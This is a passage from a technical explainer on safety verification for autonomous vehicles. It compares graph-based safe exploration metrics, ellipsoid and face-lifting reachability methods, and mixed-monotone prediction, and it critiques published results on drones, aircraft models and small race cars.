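The problem is clearest in the position row. At 0.5 m/s, the drone covers half a tile per step, so it may or may not cross into the next tile. The graph keeps both possibilities at every step, so its predictions include the drone crossing a whole tile every step, as if it were flying at 1 m/s. Mannucci and colleagues warn that tiles too large for the time step artificially accelerate the dynamics like this.

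Shorter steps make the exaggeration worse unless the tiles shrink too. With 0.1-second steps, the same half-metre tiles would allow for a drone flying at 5 m/s. But halving the tiles' width in all four continuous variables multiplies their number by 16, to 7.7 million.

Rounding also removes useful commands. Suppose a command pitches the drone forward for three steps, taking effect immediately, and the drone must not exceed its speed limit of 1.2 m/s. The drone gains at most 0.90 m/s, so the command is safe from any forward speed up to 0.30 m/s. The graph allows it only from forward speeds below 0.12 m/s.

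### Two ways to score a command

Mannucci and colleagues proposed two metrics for ranking the candidates. The operative metric uses warnings from the vehicle's sensors. It gives every tile one of four values:

- 1 if the vehicle has visited it
- 0 if the sensors have shown it to be safe
- −100 if it is unknown
- −1,000,000 if it may be fatal

All tiles start as unknown. When the sensors report no danger, every tile entirely within their range becomes safe. When they report danger, every unknown tile at least partly within range becomes possibly fatal.

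A command's score is the average value of the tiles in its predicted set. If all 50 tiles in a set are safe, the score is 0. Replacing one with an unknown tile lowers the score to −2, and replacing one with a possibly fatal tile lowers it to −20,000. A set with one possibly fatal tile and the rest safe therefore scores lower than a set made up entirely of unknown tiles, unless it contains 10,000 tiles or more.

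The proximity metric favours commands that keep the vehicle near states it has already visited. It measures the distance between two tiles as

dist(τ, τ′) = √(Σ ρᵢ²(τᵢ − τ′ᵢ)²),

where τᵢ and τ′ᵢ are the tile numbers for variable i and ρᵢ is a weight chosen by the designer. Variables that the vehicle finds hard to correct receive larger weights. For the quadrotor, the weights are 5 for each position coordinate, 2 for speed, and 1 for heading and pitch.

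The score is the negative of the distance from the centre of the predicted set to the nearest visited tile, minus 0.3 times the distance from the centre to the furthest tile in the set. The second term penalises uncertain predictions. Suppose the centre lies two position tiles and three heading tiles from the nearest visited tile. With a weight of 5 per position tile and 1 per heading tile, the distance is √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4. If the furthest tile in the set lies one position tile from the centre, the penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the score is −11.9.

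This score does not account for danger, so Mannucci and colleagues require a separate check that discards or heavily penalises commands that could reach a possibly fatal tile.

### The 2016 tests

In the quadrotor test, the drone had to fly for 300 steps, or 150 seconds, without hitting a wall or exceeding the speed limits. It lasted 9.65 seconds on average with random actions, but completed every run with the operative metric. In those runs, it usually steered away from walls, but sometimes reversed when heading for a corner.

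The sensor range lets the drone map most of the room without going near the walls. The drone receives a warning within 2.5 m of a wall. At 2.6 m it receives none, so the tiles ahead of it count as safe up to half a metre from the wall. The last tile before the wall stays unknown because the sensors cover only part of it.

With the proximity metric, the drone completed 44% of the runs. If it happened to turn early on, it learned to repeat the turn and circled indefinitely. At 0.5 m/s, the circle has a radius of about half a metre, so the flight was safe, but the drone explored almost nothing. If it did not turn, it drifted towards a wall and pitched back to reverse, which worked at low speed but could end in a collision at higher speeds.

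The aircraft test gave a different result, with the controller completing 15.7% of the runs using the operative metric and 22% using the proximity metric. A successful run lasts 600 steps, or one minute. Random actions kept the aircraft within its limits for six seconds on average. The aircraft has four variables (altitude, pitch angle, angle of attack and pitch rate), and each is cut into 25 intervals, which makes 390,625 tiles. The controller can choose among four elevator deflections (2 or 4 degrees in either direction) and three command lengths, giving 12 candidates. The elevator's effect is uncertain by 5%.

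Under the operative metric, the aircraft sank uncorrected because the horizon was short, and coarse tiles probably contributed. If the elevator coefficients apply to degrees of deflection, the largest deflection changes the pitch rate by about 2.6 degrees per second in one step, while a tile is 7.2 degrees per second wide. Deflections of 2 and 4 degrees in the same direction from the tile around level flight would then lead to the same pitch-rate tiles, so the first step of the prediction would not distinguish a gentle correction from a firm one.

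The proximity metric kept the aircraft flying longer, for an average of 35 seconds compared with 15, because it penalised changes in altitude. But it tended to preserve whatever flight path the aircraft first took. In one run, the aircraft pitched down at the start and kept descending until no safe command remained after about 27 seconds. The controller then chose actions at random and failed.

### A replication with different success rates

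In his Delft master's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Nunes (2019) repeated both tests and added a combined metric. He took the models from Mannucci's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online Robust Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), and his settings match those from 2016. The combined metric uses the proximity score until the sensors give a warning, and the operative score while the warning lasts. Nunes also tried the opposite arrangement, which performed worse.

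| Task | Metric | Success in 2016 | Success in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Operative | 100% | 99% |
| Quadrotor | Proximity | 44% | 7% |
| Quadrotor | Combined | – | 28% |
| Aircraft | Operative | 15.7% | 54% |
| Aircraft | Proximity | 22% | 90% |
| Aircraft | Combined | – | 88% |

Nunes flew 100 runs for each result. With that many runs, chance typically moves a success rate by up to ten percentage points, so it cannot explain a rise from 22% to 90%. Nunes does not discuss the differences from the 2016 results. One possible cause is what the controller does when every command looks unsafe. The 2016 controller chose an action at random, which soon ended the flight. Nunes's controller, as described, always takes the highest-scoring command, which would give a sinking aircraft a better chance of recovering. This does not explain why the proximity metric did so much worse with the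 quadrotor. Because results vary this much between implementations, the figures for a single one are weak evidence of how safe the method is.

In both versions, the operative metric works better for the quadrotor and the proximity metric works better for the aircraft. Nunes recommends the combined metric to designers who do not know which of these two will suit their task, because it beat the worse one in both tests. Judging by his own success rates with intervals, however, the operative metric is the better choice for those designers. Its lower success rate on the two tasks was 54%, compared with 28% for the combined metric, and its average was also higher.

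### Updating labels takes longer than predicting

Mannucci and colleagues published no run times for their method. Nunes timed the aircraft task on a laptop with an Intel i5-8250U processor. The aircraft needs a new decision every 0.1 seconds. Each step took 0.334 seconds with the operative metric, more than three times the limit, and 0.736 seconds with the combined metric. With the proximity metric, each step took 0.000656 seconds. Dividing Nunes's total time for the proximity runs by the number of steps flown gives 0.00094 seconds, but both figures are less than a hundredth of the limit.

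Prediction itself is therefore fast. The 12 candidates contain 48 steps in total, so if the program predicted each command separately, one step took at most 14 to 20 microseconds.

According to Nunes, most of the operative metric's computing time goes to updating tile values. At every time step, a loop checks whether the value of each tile within sensor range should change. The aircraft's sensors cover 30 ft of altitude and 6 degrees of angle of attack in each direction, or about 9 by 11 tiles. If the program updates these for every pitch angle and pitch rate, it checks 9 × 11 × 25 × 25, or roughly 62,000, tiles. At 5 microseconds each, this takes about 0.3 seconds, which agrees well with the measured time.

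Nunes concluded that the operative and combined metrics could not run in real time and suggested looking for a more efficient way to update or store the values. Because the warnings in this task depend only on altitude and angle of attack, a program could keep one safety label for each of the 625 combinations of these two variables and list the visited states separately. It would then update about a hundred labels per step instead of 62,000.

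The proximity metric is fast partly because Nunes's version leaves out a danger check. Mannucci and colleagues combine the metric with a check for possibly fatal tiles, which requires up-to-date labels. Nunes's controller takes the command with the best proximity score and updates labels only for the operative and combined metrics. His fastest time therefore covers prediction and ranking but not the danger check, and leaving out the check may also have contributed to the drone's low success rate.

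### Replacing boxes with ellipsoids

The interval model requires the limits on the uncertainty to be known before flight. Nunes tested an alternative that estimates the model's error from data and predicts with ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres that can point in any direction. He adapted it from *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, a 2018 conference paper by Torsten Koller and others. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended the method in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on an inverted pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart.

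An ellipsoid with centre p consists of all states x for which

(x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1,

where the matrix Q determines its size, shape and direction. If a linear model turns every state x into Ax + b, the ellipsoid becomes another ellipsoid, with centre Ap + b and matrix AQAᵀ. This step is exact. A turning set needs no larger enclosure, whereas an upright box would grow with every turn.

The real vehicle differs from the model, so Koller and colleagues write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the known model and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates g and returns a standard deviation σ for each state variable. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error lies within βσ of the estimate, where β is a factor that depends on the required confidence. One prediction then takes four steps:

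1. Move the ellipsoid with a linear approximation of h, and shift its centre by the estimated error.
2. Calculate an error margin for each state variable, d = βσ + ½L_∇h l² + L_g l. Here l is the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its furthest point, L_∇h limits how much h can curve, and L_g limits how quickly the error can change from one state to another.
3. Enclose the box formed by these margins in a second ellipsoid.
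4. Add the two ellipsoids and enclose the sum in a new one.

The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Koller and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid with matrix (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂, where c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂) and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, Q is the square of the half-width, and the formula reduces to ordinary addition. Half-widths of 3 and 4 cm give c = 0.75 and a new Q of 21 + 28 = 49, which is a half-width of 7 cm. In several dimensions, the new ellipsoid usually includes some states outside the exact sum.

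The guarantee is weaker than with intervals because it holds only with high probability. It also requires that the error function belongs to a class that suits the Gaussian process and that the designer knows a limit on the function's complexity. To prove safety, Koller and colleagues also assume a controller that keeps the vehicle safe in a known region, and they plan a way back to that region at every step. Nunes uses the ellipsoids with the metrics but does not plan a way back, so the proof does not cover his version.

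To estimate the error, Nunes placed the simulated aircraft in level flight 50 times, applied a random elevator deflection for one step and compared the result with the prediction. He used the average and the spread of these 50 errors for the Gaussian process. A real aircraft cannot return to exactly the same state 50 times before it starts learning.

The task also made the estimate unusually easy. Only the elevator's effect was uncertain, and in a linear model the resulting error is the same in every state, so samples from level flight are enough to estimate it. They would not be enough if the error grew with speed, as it would with a wrong value for drag.

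Nunes left the quadrotor out of this test because its pitch setting jumps between three values, which the ellipsoids cannot represent. The aircraft gave these results:

| Metric | Success, intervals | Success, ellipsoids | Time per step, intervals | Time per step, ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative | 54% | 11% | 0.334 s | 0.493 s |
| Proximity | 90% | 85% | 0.000656 s | 0.0095 s |
| Combined | 88% | 81% | 0.736 s | 0.486 s |

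The small declines for the proximity and combined metrics could be due to chance, and average flight times with both metrics rose slightly. The operative metric's fall from 54% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance. In many of these runs, the aircraft could not recover from a climb or descent.

Repeated enclosure may explain the fall. With four state variables, the smallest ellipsoid around a box reaches twice as far along each axis as the box. Nunes uses the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes to find which tiles it covers. If this amounts to putting another box around the ellipsoid, the error region grows to 2⁴ = 16 times its original volume. A single possibly fatal tile in the added space can ruin an operative score. The proximity score depends mainly on the centre of the set and less on its size.

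With ellipsoids, the combined metric's run time fell by about a third, from 0.736 to 0.486 seconds, while the proximity metric's rose at least tenfold. These measurements contradict Nunes's statement that ellipsoids slightly increased the run time for all three metrics. Label updates take up most of the run time for the operative and combined metrics, so the proximity metric gives the clearest measure of how much computing time the ellipsoids add. It took 0.0095 seconds to predict 48 steps, or about 0.2 ms per step, which still leaves nine tenths of the aircraft's time step free.

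## Quadcopters that refine their predictions until the deadline

The Delft graph does the prediction work before take-off, but it suits only models with few state variables. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) avoids this limit by computing predictions while the system is running. It uses an anytime algorithm, which produces a rough result quickly and improves it for as long as time remains. Even the rough result is a valid over-approximation, so a safety check can use it if the computer has no time for a better one.

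Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, use these predictions to decide when an unverified controller must hand over to a simple backup. They tested the method on a model of an inverted pendulum. Online prediction let the unverified controller stay in charge over a set of states 227% larger than a region calculated in advance. According to their simulations, no method could have made the set more than 247% larger.

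### Moving the faces of a box

The algorithm is based on face-lifting, which stores the predicted set as a box and moves its faces as time advances. A box with n state variables has 2n faces. The engineer supplies a function that returns the lowest and highest rate of change of each variable anywhere in a given box. If these limits include the effects of wind and uncertain parameters, the function serves as a bounding model. One step works as follows:

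1. The program finds the highest outward speed on each face and estimates how far the face would move in a chosen time step.
2. It builds a strip of that width next to the face.
3. It calculates the speed limits again for the whole strip, because states may move faster there than on the face itself. If the estimated width doubles, or a face that seemed to move inwards turns out to move outwards, the program rebuilds the strip.
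4. It calculates how soon any face could cross its strip at the highest speed.
5. It advances time by that amount, moves all the faces and repeats the procedure with the new box.

Some faces of the box move inwards. When a drone flies forward, for example, the rear face follows the front face, so the box travels with the drone.

No state can cross a strip before the time calculated in step 4. The old box and its strips therefore contain the vehicle throughout each advance, as a collision check requires. Each advance covers at least half the chosen time step, so a two-second prediction with 0.1-second steps needs at most 40 advances.

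### Halving the step

A one-dimensional example shows how smaller steps tighten the box. Suppose an unstable aircraft's pitch angle starts within 1 degree of level, and any deviation grows at a rate equal to its size, so a 1-degree deviation starts growing at 1 degree per second. After one second, the true limit is e ≈ 2.72 degrees from level in either direction.

With a chosen step of 0.5 seconds, the upper face starts at 1 degree and should move by about 0.5 degrees, so the strip runs from 1 to 1.5 degrees. At the strip's outer edge, the deviation grows at 1.5 degrees per second, so a state could cross the strip in 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 seconds. The program moves the face to 1.5 degrees and advances time by 0.33 seconds. Two more steps move the face to 2.25 and then 3.38 degrees, bringing the total time to 1 second.

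The program then starts again from the original box with half the step:

| Chosen step (s) | Steps needed | Predicted limit | Excess over true limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.38° | 0.66° |
| 0.25 | 5 | 3.05° | 0.33° |
| 0.125 | 9 | 2.89° | 0.17° |
| 0.0625 | 17 | 2.80° | 0.08° |

Each pass roughly doubles the work and halves the excess. If the aircraft has to stay within 3 degrees, the third pass is the first that can prove it will. A fourth pass is unnecessary, because an over-approximation within the limit is already sufficient proof. A computer comparing several candidate commands could use the remaining time to check the next one.

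Restarting takes up about half of the computing time, because the four passes take 34 steps in total, twice as many as the last pass alone. But it means the computer has a valid set from the end of the first pass, after only three steps.

Smaller steps do not remove the wrapping effect. In the earlier example of the rotating square, face-lifting moves each side outwards at the speed of its fastest corner, so a quarter turn enlarges the sides of the box by a factor of e^(π/2) ≈ 4.8 even with infinitely small steps. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls errors poorly over long periods. They accept this because each step needs little computation, and the amount typically grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

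### Eight quadcopters that exchange predictions

*Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) uses face-lifting to check for collisions between eight simulated quadcopters. The quadcopters search an area together at the same altitude, so the model of each one needs only four variables, a position and a speed in each horizontal direction. Every 200 ms, each quadcopter's controller chooses a new pitch and roll angle. The quadcopter then spends 10 ms predicting its own motion over the next two seconds, checks that it will not break its speed limit, and sends the prediction to the others.

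A prediction consists of hundreds of boxes, which is too much data to send, so each quadcopter sends the interval hull, the smallest upright box that contains all of them. A convex hull, which wraps around the boxes without filling in the corners, would be tighter, but Tran and colleagues found it too slow to compute during flight.

The receiving quadcopter calculates the smallest distance between this hull and its own. If the distance exceeds a set minimum, the two quadcopters cannot collide while both predictions remain valid. Otherwise the result is "uncertain".

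Tran and colleagues measured the average time for each task:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the hull | 0.05–0.06 ms |
| Transferring one message | 1.05–2.64 ms |
| Decoding one message | 0.02 ms |
| Checking one pair for collisions | 0.03–0.14 ms |
| Total, including prediction and seven incoming messages | 18–29 ms |

The total leaves most of the 200 ms free, and Tran and colleagues estimate that the method could handle between 64 and 168 quadcopters. The estimate depends on the network continuing to work well. With 64 quadcopters, each would receive 63 messages per period, so the fleet would receive 4,032, compared with 56 for eight quadcopters. On a shared wireless network, the transfer time per message would probably rise.

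The total also assumes that prediction takes exactly 10 ms, which is its budget, not a measured time. The published algorithm checks the elapsed time only after each pass, so it can exceed the budget. If successive passes take 1, 2, 4 and 8 ms, the third ends at 7 ms, so the program starts the fourth and finishes at 15 ms. An overrun of 5 ms does little harm in a 200 ms period, but it could be serious for a faster vehicle with a shorter period.

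### What the interval hull leaves out

An interval hull takes little time to send and compare, but it makes the check more conservative. If a quadcopter flies diagonally at 3 m/s for two seconds, it covers a narrow path 6 m long. The hull of that path is a square with sides of about 4.2 m, most of which the quadcopter never enters.

The hull also discards when the quadcopter reaches each position. Suppose one quadcopter flies through a crossing after half a second and another after 1.8 seconds. Their hulls overlap, so the check returns "uncertain", even though the quadcopters would miss each other by a wide margin. Sending ten smaller hulls, each covering 0.2 seconds, would separate the two flights and still require far less data than sending hundreds of boxes.

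In one logged check, the first quadcopter's hull runs from −264 to 1,034 along one axis and the second's from 1,960 to 2,040, so they are at least 926 units apart, and the required minimum is 100. The units are probably millimetres, although the paper gives the speed limit as 500 m/s, which is far too fast for a quadcopter. At the speeds in the log, the first quadcopter could travel at most about 660 mm in two seconds, but its hull is almost 1,300 mm long. The check still succeeded because the quadcopters were far apart, but in a tighter formation the extra length could have caused a false alarm.

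The assumed GPS error may be too small near the origin. Tran and colleagues set it to 2%, apparently of the coordinate, since a position of 2,000 in the log becomes an interval from 1,960 to 2,040. If so, a quadcopter close to the origin would have almost no position error, which is unrealistic for GPS.

### How delay and clock error shorten a prediction's life

A received prediction is useful only if it still covers some of the future. Suppose the sender starts its prediction at time t_s, according to its own clock, and predicts T seconds ahead. The clocks of the sender and the receiver may be wrong by up to δ_s and δ_r. If the receiver's clock shows t, the sender's prediction remains useful for

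t_s + T − δ_s − δ_r − t.

The receiver subtracts both errors because one clock may be slow while the other is fast. Its own prediction must not have expired either.

In the logged check, the sender's prediction was valid until 51.074 seconds past the minute, and the receiver ran the check at 49.423. That left 1.651 seconds. Each clock could be off by up to 3 ms, so the receiver subtracted 6 ms and could rule out a collision for the next 1.645 seconds.

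Delay shortened this prediction far more than clock error did. The check happened 348 ms after the sender started predicting, although computing the set and transferring the message should take only about 13 ms on average. In another logged exchange, the transfer alone took about 66 ms. Average times are therefore a poor guide to how old a particular prediction will be when the receiver uses it.

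A two-second horizon gives some protection against lost messages. With 1.645 seconds left, the receiver could miss the next eight updates before the prediction expired. Clock error would matter more if the quadcopters sent separate hulls for short intervals, because the receiver would have to match intervals from two clocks and widen each hull to allow for 6 ms of motion, or 6 cm at 10 m/s.

A more serious limit on how long a prediction remains valid comes from the controller, which chooses new pitch and roll angles after 200 ms. The quadcopter computes the prediction as if it will hold its current angles for the full two seconds. Tran and colleagues prove that the set contains every possible trajectory, but only while the angles stay the same. Forward acceleration is g tan θ, where g is gravitational acceleration and θ is the pitch angle. If a level quadcopter pitches by 10 degrees after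 200 ms, it accelerates at 1.7 m/s² and is about 2.8 m from its predicted position at the end of the two seconds.

The receiver cannot detect this change until a new message arrives, so the guarantee of 1.645 seconds without a collision is too strong. The sender could include every pitch angle within 10 degrees of the current one in its prediction, but this would extend the hull by about 3.5 m in each direction.

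### Missed deadlines on small race cars

Tran and colleagues left tests on real vehicles to future work. The best timing measurements come from a later study of ground vehicles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) used face-lifting to check the steering commands of one-tenth-scale race cars, both simulated and real. The car receives a new command every 50 ms, and the computer has either 10 or 25 ms to predict one second ahead.

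Their program avoids most overruns by estimating the time for the next pass before starting it. It assumes the pass will take twice as long as the previous one, adds a margin, and stops if too little time remains. On a laptop running the simulated cars, it completed about four passes in 7 ms with the smaller budget and five in 15 ms with the larger one. These times fit a first pass of about half a millisecond, with each later pass taking twice as long as the one before. A sixth pass would have ended after about 31 ms, so the extra 15 ms of budget allowed only one more halving of the step.

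The real cars carried a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues report the missed deadlines for four learned controllers on these cars in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The table combines these results with those for the simulated cars. A missed deadline here appears to mean that the check exceeded its time budget, even if it finished within the 50 ms control period.

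| Test | Missed with 10 ms budget | Missed with 25 ms budget |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars, laptop | 0.13–0.27% | 2.62–2.83% |
| Real cars, Jetson TX2 | 0.46–1.74% | 0.00–0.07% |

At 20 checks per second, a rate of 1.74% means about one late result every three seconds, and 0.07% means about one every 70 seconds.

The track probably contributed to the very low rates on the real cars. Most of it was less than a metre wide, so the predicted boxes often touched a wall. When this happens, the program abandons the pass and restarts with half the step, until the step becomes too small for reliable arithmetic. Musau and colleagues found that the real cars regularly reached this limit. The average check ended after about 10 ms of the 25 ms allowed. A drone in open air would have fewer abandoned passes and might use more of the available time.

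The cars also had less to compute on board than a self-contained drone would. Musau and colleagues ran the learned controllers on a separate computer because the camera-based controller needed too much of the Jetson's capacity.

Occasional delays can be much longer than the average. With the camera-based controller at 1 m/s and a budget of 25 ms, the slowest check in each run took 31.6 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms over five runs. These figures would fit the slowest check taking about 24 ms in four runs and more than 60 ms in the fifth. In that case, the result of that last check would have arrived after the next command was due, too late to be useful.

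### How often the check raises an alarm

Musau and colleagues did not measure how many of the alarms were false, but simulated runs in which the car ignored them give some indication. A controller that steers towards the widest gap completed five one-minute runs at 1 m/s, among obstacles and other cars, without a collision, although the check labelled 36% of the controller's actions unsafe.

Loose boxes are only part of the reason. The check determines whether a car could crash if it held the same steering angle for one second, but the controller chooses a new angle after 50 ms. In a bend, a normal steering angle may lead the car into a wall if held long enough. An alarm can therefore be correct about the danger of holding that angle even though the car would have changed its steering before reaching the wall.

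Greater uncertainty about the car's dynamics makes alarms more frequent. In another set of simulations, Musau and colleagues widened the ranges of the model's parameters and measured the total area of the predicted boxes. They also recorded how often the learned controller stayed in charge:

| Parameter uncertainty | Median area of boxes | Learned controller in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 80% |
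| 10% | 7.5 | 80% |
| 20% | 14.6 | 63% |
| 30% | 24.1 | 45% |
| 45% | 47.7 | 38% |

These simulations gave the program the car's exact position. When the program had to estimate the position from sensor data, the learned controller controlled the car only 1.6% of the time at 45% uncertainty. A vehicle that starts with a poor model would therefore rarely get to try its learned controller's commands.

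On the real track, the learned controllers drove the cars 9 to 26% of the time, and none of the 80 runs ended in a collision. The simulated cars in the same conference paper had 93 collisions in 1,440 runs, even with the check active. Musau and colleagues eliminated these collisions in additional tests by predicting further ahead. They had not proved the backup controller safe, so a car could pass a check and still enter a lead-to-fatal state.

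Unnecessary alarms can be dangerous if the backup is poor. Switching to the backup reduced collisions in most of the simulated races, but with the gap-following controller at 0.5 m/s and the smaller number of opponents, it raised the collision rate from zero to 100%. Musau and colleagues do not explain this result. The backup drove at no more than 0.3 m/s while the opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so the opponents may have run into it.

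### Guaranteeing the time as well as the set

Face-lifting guarantees that a completed set is valid, but not that the computer will finish it on time. The cars used ordinary Linux, which can pause the prediction to run another program. A timer could make the latest completed pass available at the deadline, but Linux may delay the timer too. Musau and colleagues note that a real-time operating system, which lets programmers give urgent tasks priority, would be a better choice.

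To show that the prediction fits into the available time, engineers need to know its worst-case execution time as well as its priority. This is an upper limit on how long the prediction can take on a particular processor. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) modifies the anytime algorithm so that engineers can calculate this limit. A single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of steps, so the program can choose a precision that fits into the remaining time instead of starting another pass that might not finish.

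The lowest limit they obtained on an Infineon XMC4500, a processor for embedded control systems, was 32.861 ms. That would fit within the cars' 50 ms control period but exceed both budgets that Musau and colleagues used. In the earlier example, which left 80 ms for prediction, one such processor could guarantee only two checks per decision.

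## Bounding a multirotor's motion with one enlarged simulation

Mixed-monotone reachability predicts a box of possible states with a single simulation. It simulates the lower and upper corners of the box together, so it needs twice as many equations as an ordinary simulation. Because the programmer chooses the number of steps in advance, the computing time is easier to predict than that of an anytime algorithm, which keeps restarting with smaller steps until the deadline. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) ran the method on board two quadrotors and kept them from colliding.

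### Sorting the influences on each variable

The computer moves the lower corner using the lowest possible rate of change of every state variable, and the upper corner using the highest. For example, a drone might return to a hover point with the acceleration −2x − v + w, where x is its distance past the point, v is its speed and w is the effect of wind. A stronger tailwind raises the acceleration and a greater distance lowers it, so the acceleration is lowest with the weakest tailwind and the greatest distance.

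A decomposition function does this sorting for every variable. If the dynamics are dx/dt = F(x, w), the decomposition function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) takes two copies of the state and the disturbance. Influences that raise a rate use the first copy, and influences that lower it use the second. Llanes and colleagues require that:

- d(x, w, x, w) = F(x, w), so that two equal copies give the ordinary dynamics
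- the rate dᵢ of variable i never falls when w, or any variable in x other than xᵢ, rises
- dᵢ never rises when ŵ or any variable in x̂ rises

Engineers call a system with such a function mixed monotone. The lower corner x_lo and the upper corner x_hi of its box follow the embedding system

dx_lo/dt = d(x_lo, w_lo, x_hi, w_hi)

dx_hi/dt = d(x_hi, w_hi, x_lo, w_lo),

where w_lo and w_hi are the limits of the disturbance. For n state variables, this makes 2n equations with no unknown quantities left in them.

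The box contains every possible trajectory because none can cross a face. Suppose a trajectory reaches the upper face of variable i, where xᵢ equals its upper limit. The other variables and the disturbance are still within their limits, so under the conditions above, xᵢ can rise no faster than dᵢ(x_hi, w_hi, x_lo, w_lo). The face itself moves at that speed, so the trajectory cannot cross it. The same argument applies to the lower faces.

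Since the argument concerns only states on a face, the computer can use the exact value of xᵢ there. This keeps the stabilising effect of drag. If a speed v changes at the rate −v, the box around it shrinks to 37% of its width in one second. Interval arithmetic over the whole box would lose this effect, and the box would instead grow to 2.7 times its width.

### A return to hover, calculated by hand

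Suppose the drone starts at rest exactly 1 m past its hover point, and the wind changes its acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s² in either direction. The decomposition function is d₁ = v for the position and d₂ = −2x̂ − v + w for the speed. The embedding system has four equations:

- dx_lo/dt = v_lo
- dv_lo/dt = −2x_hi − v_lo − 0.1
- dx_hi/dt = v_hi
- dv_hi/dt = −2x_lo − v_hi + 0.1

At the start, the lower corner accelerates at −2.1 m/s² and the upper corner at −1.9 m/s². Steps of 0.1 seconds give:

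| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.210 to −0.190 |
| 0.2 | 0.979 to 0.981 | −0.399 to −0.361 |
| 0.3 | 0.939 to 0.945 | −0.565 to −0.511 |

With much smaller steps, the box after one second covers positions from 0.33 to 0.41 m, while the drone can reach only 0.34 to 0.40 m. The box is slightly too wide because the equation for the lower speed uses the upper position, even though the drone cannot be at both ends of the box at once.

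An engineer could also run an ordinary simulation from every corner of a starting box, but with eight variables this takes 2⁸ = 256 runs. One run of the embedding system takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs, according to *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

For nonlinear dynamics, the corner runs also give no guarantee. For example, a drone whose thrust equals its weight might have a roll angle anywhere between −10 and 10 degrees. Both extremes tilt the thrust equally, so both simulations predict that the drone sinks 0.30 m in two seconds. Neither simulation covers a level drone, which would not sink.

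### Two quadrotors sent to the same point

Llanes and colleagues restricted their two quadrotors to one vertical plane. Their model has eight variables: each vehicle's horizontal speed, vertical speed and roll angle, and the horizontal and vertical distances between the vehicles. The controller sets each quadrotor's thrust and roll rate. *Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2021) describes an earlier version that had ten variables and ran on embedded hardware at up to 100 Hz. The later model probably eliminated two variables by replacing four position coordinates with two distances.

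The backup controller acts as if a damped spring connected the quadrotors. It pushes or pulls them until they are 1 m apart horizontally and 1 m apart vertically. Under this controller, the vehicles should stay within a small safe region around the formation. Llanes and colleagues derived the region's shape from a linear approximation and set its size numerically.

SHERPA has to search for a backup for each proposed action. Here the backup is fixed, so the computer makes one prediction per decision:

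1. It simulates the embedding system one second ahead under the backup and selects nine of the resulting boxes. Most of them lie near the time that gave the best result in the previous cycle.
2. For each box, it evaluates a function h, which is positive inside the safe region, at all 256 corners. The shape of h ensures that its lowest value in a box is at a corner. A smooth approximation of this minimum allows the computer to take derivatives, and it errs on the cautious side.
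3. It takes the best of the nine values as the safety margin Ψ. If Ψ is positive, the backup can bring the vehicles into the safe region despite the disturbances.
4. It calculates how each possible command would change Ψ and applies the one closest to the ordinary controller's choice that keeps dΨ/dt ≥ −100Ψ³. If no command qualifies, the vehicles fly the backup.

The limit in step 4 tightens rapidly as the margin shrinks. The margin may fall by at most 0.0027 per second at Ψ = 0.03, the highest value in the flight, but by only 0.0001 per second at Ψ = 0.01. The vehicles can therefore only slowly approach the limit of what the backup can correct.

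The whole calculation usually took 2.5 to 3.0 ms on a Jetson TX2, the same type of computer as the small race cars carried. This included about 0.5 ms to choose the command. Llanes and colleagues ran the program 100 times per second and estimate that it could run up to 250 times per second. The calculation times are measurements, so they don't prove a worst-case limit.

The test used two 700 g quadrotors, with cameras in the room measuring their positions. After six seconds, the ordinary controller commanded both vehicles to fly to the same point. The safety program changed the controller's commands and kept the vehicles apart. The ordinary controller was a simple position controller given a deliberately dangerous target, so the flight did not involve a learning controller.

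In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan extended the method to three dimensions and nine variables. Their backup slows a single quadrotor and returns it to the position where the prediction began. They flew the quadrotor around a circle of radius 0.5 m, with a spherical obstacle in its path. The program did not change the commands for the first ten seconds. It then predicted a collision and steered the quadrotor past the obstacle. They do not report a computing time.

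### Where the flight test was easy

The 2022 flight gives good evidence of the method's speed but little about the size of its boxes. Llanes and colleagues limited the horizontal disturbance to 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², which moves a quadrotor a quarter of a micrometre in one second. A gust that accelerates it at 0.1 m/s² would move it 5 cm in the same time. The prediction also starts from a single measured state, with no allowance for measurement error, so the boxes were close to points.

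The published condition also has a gap. It requires the box to lie in the safe region at some moment within the second, but it does not constrain the earlier boxes. Llanes and colleagues state that the backup avoids collisions on the way, but the designer would have to establish this separately.

Adding state variables also adds a lot of computation. The embedding system grows in proportion to their number, but the number of corners at which the program evaluates h doubles with each one. Nine variables give 512 corners per box, and a full quadrotor model with twelve gives 4,096. Llanes and colleagues name this as the main limit on larger systems. A check that compares position limits with a wall would avoid this problem, because the box already gives those limits.

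### Hundreds of boxes on a graphics processor

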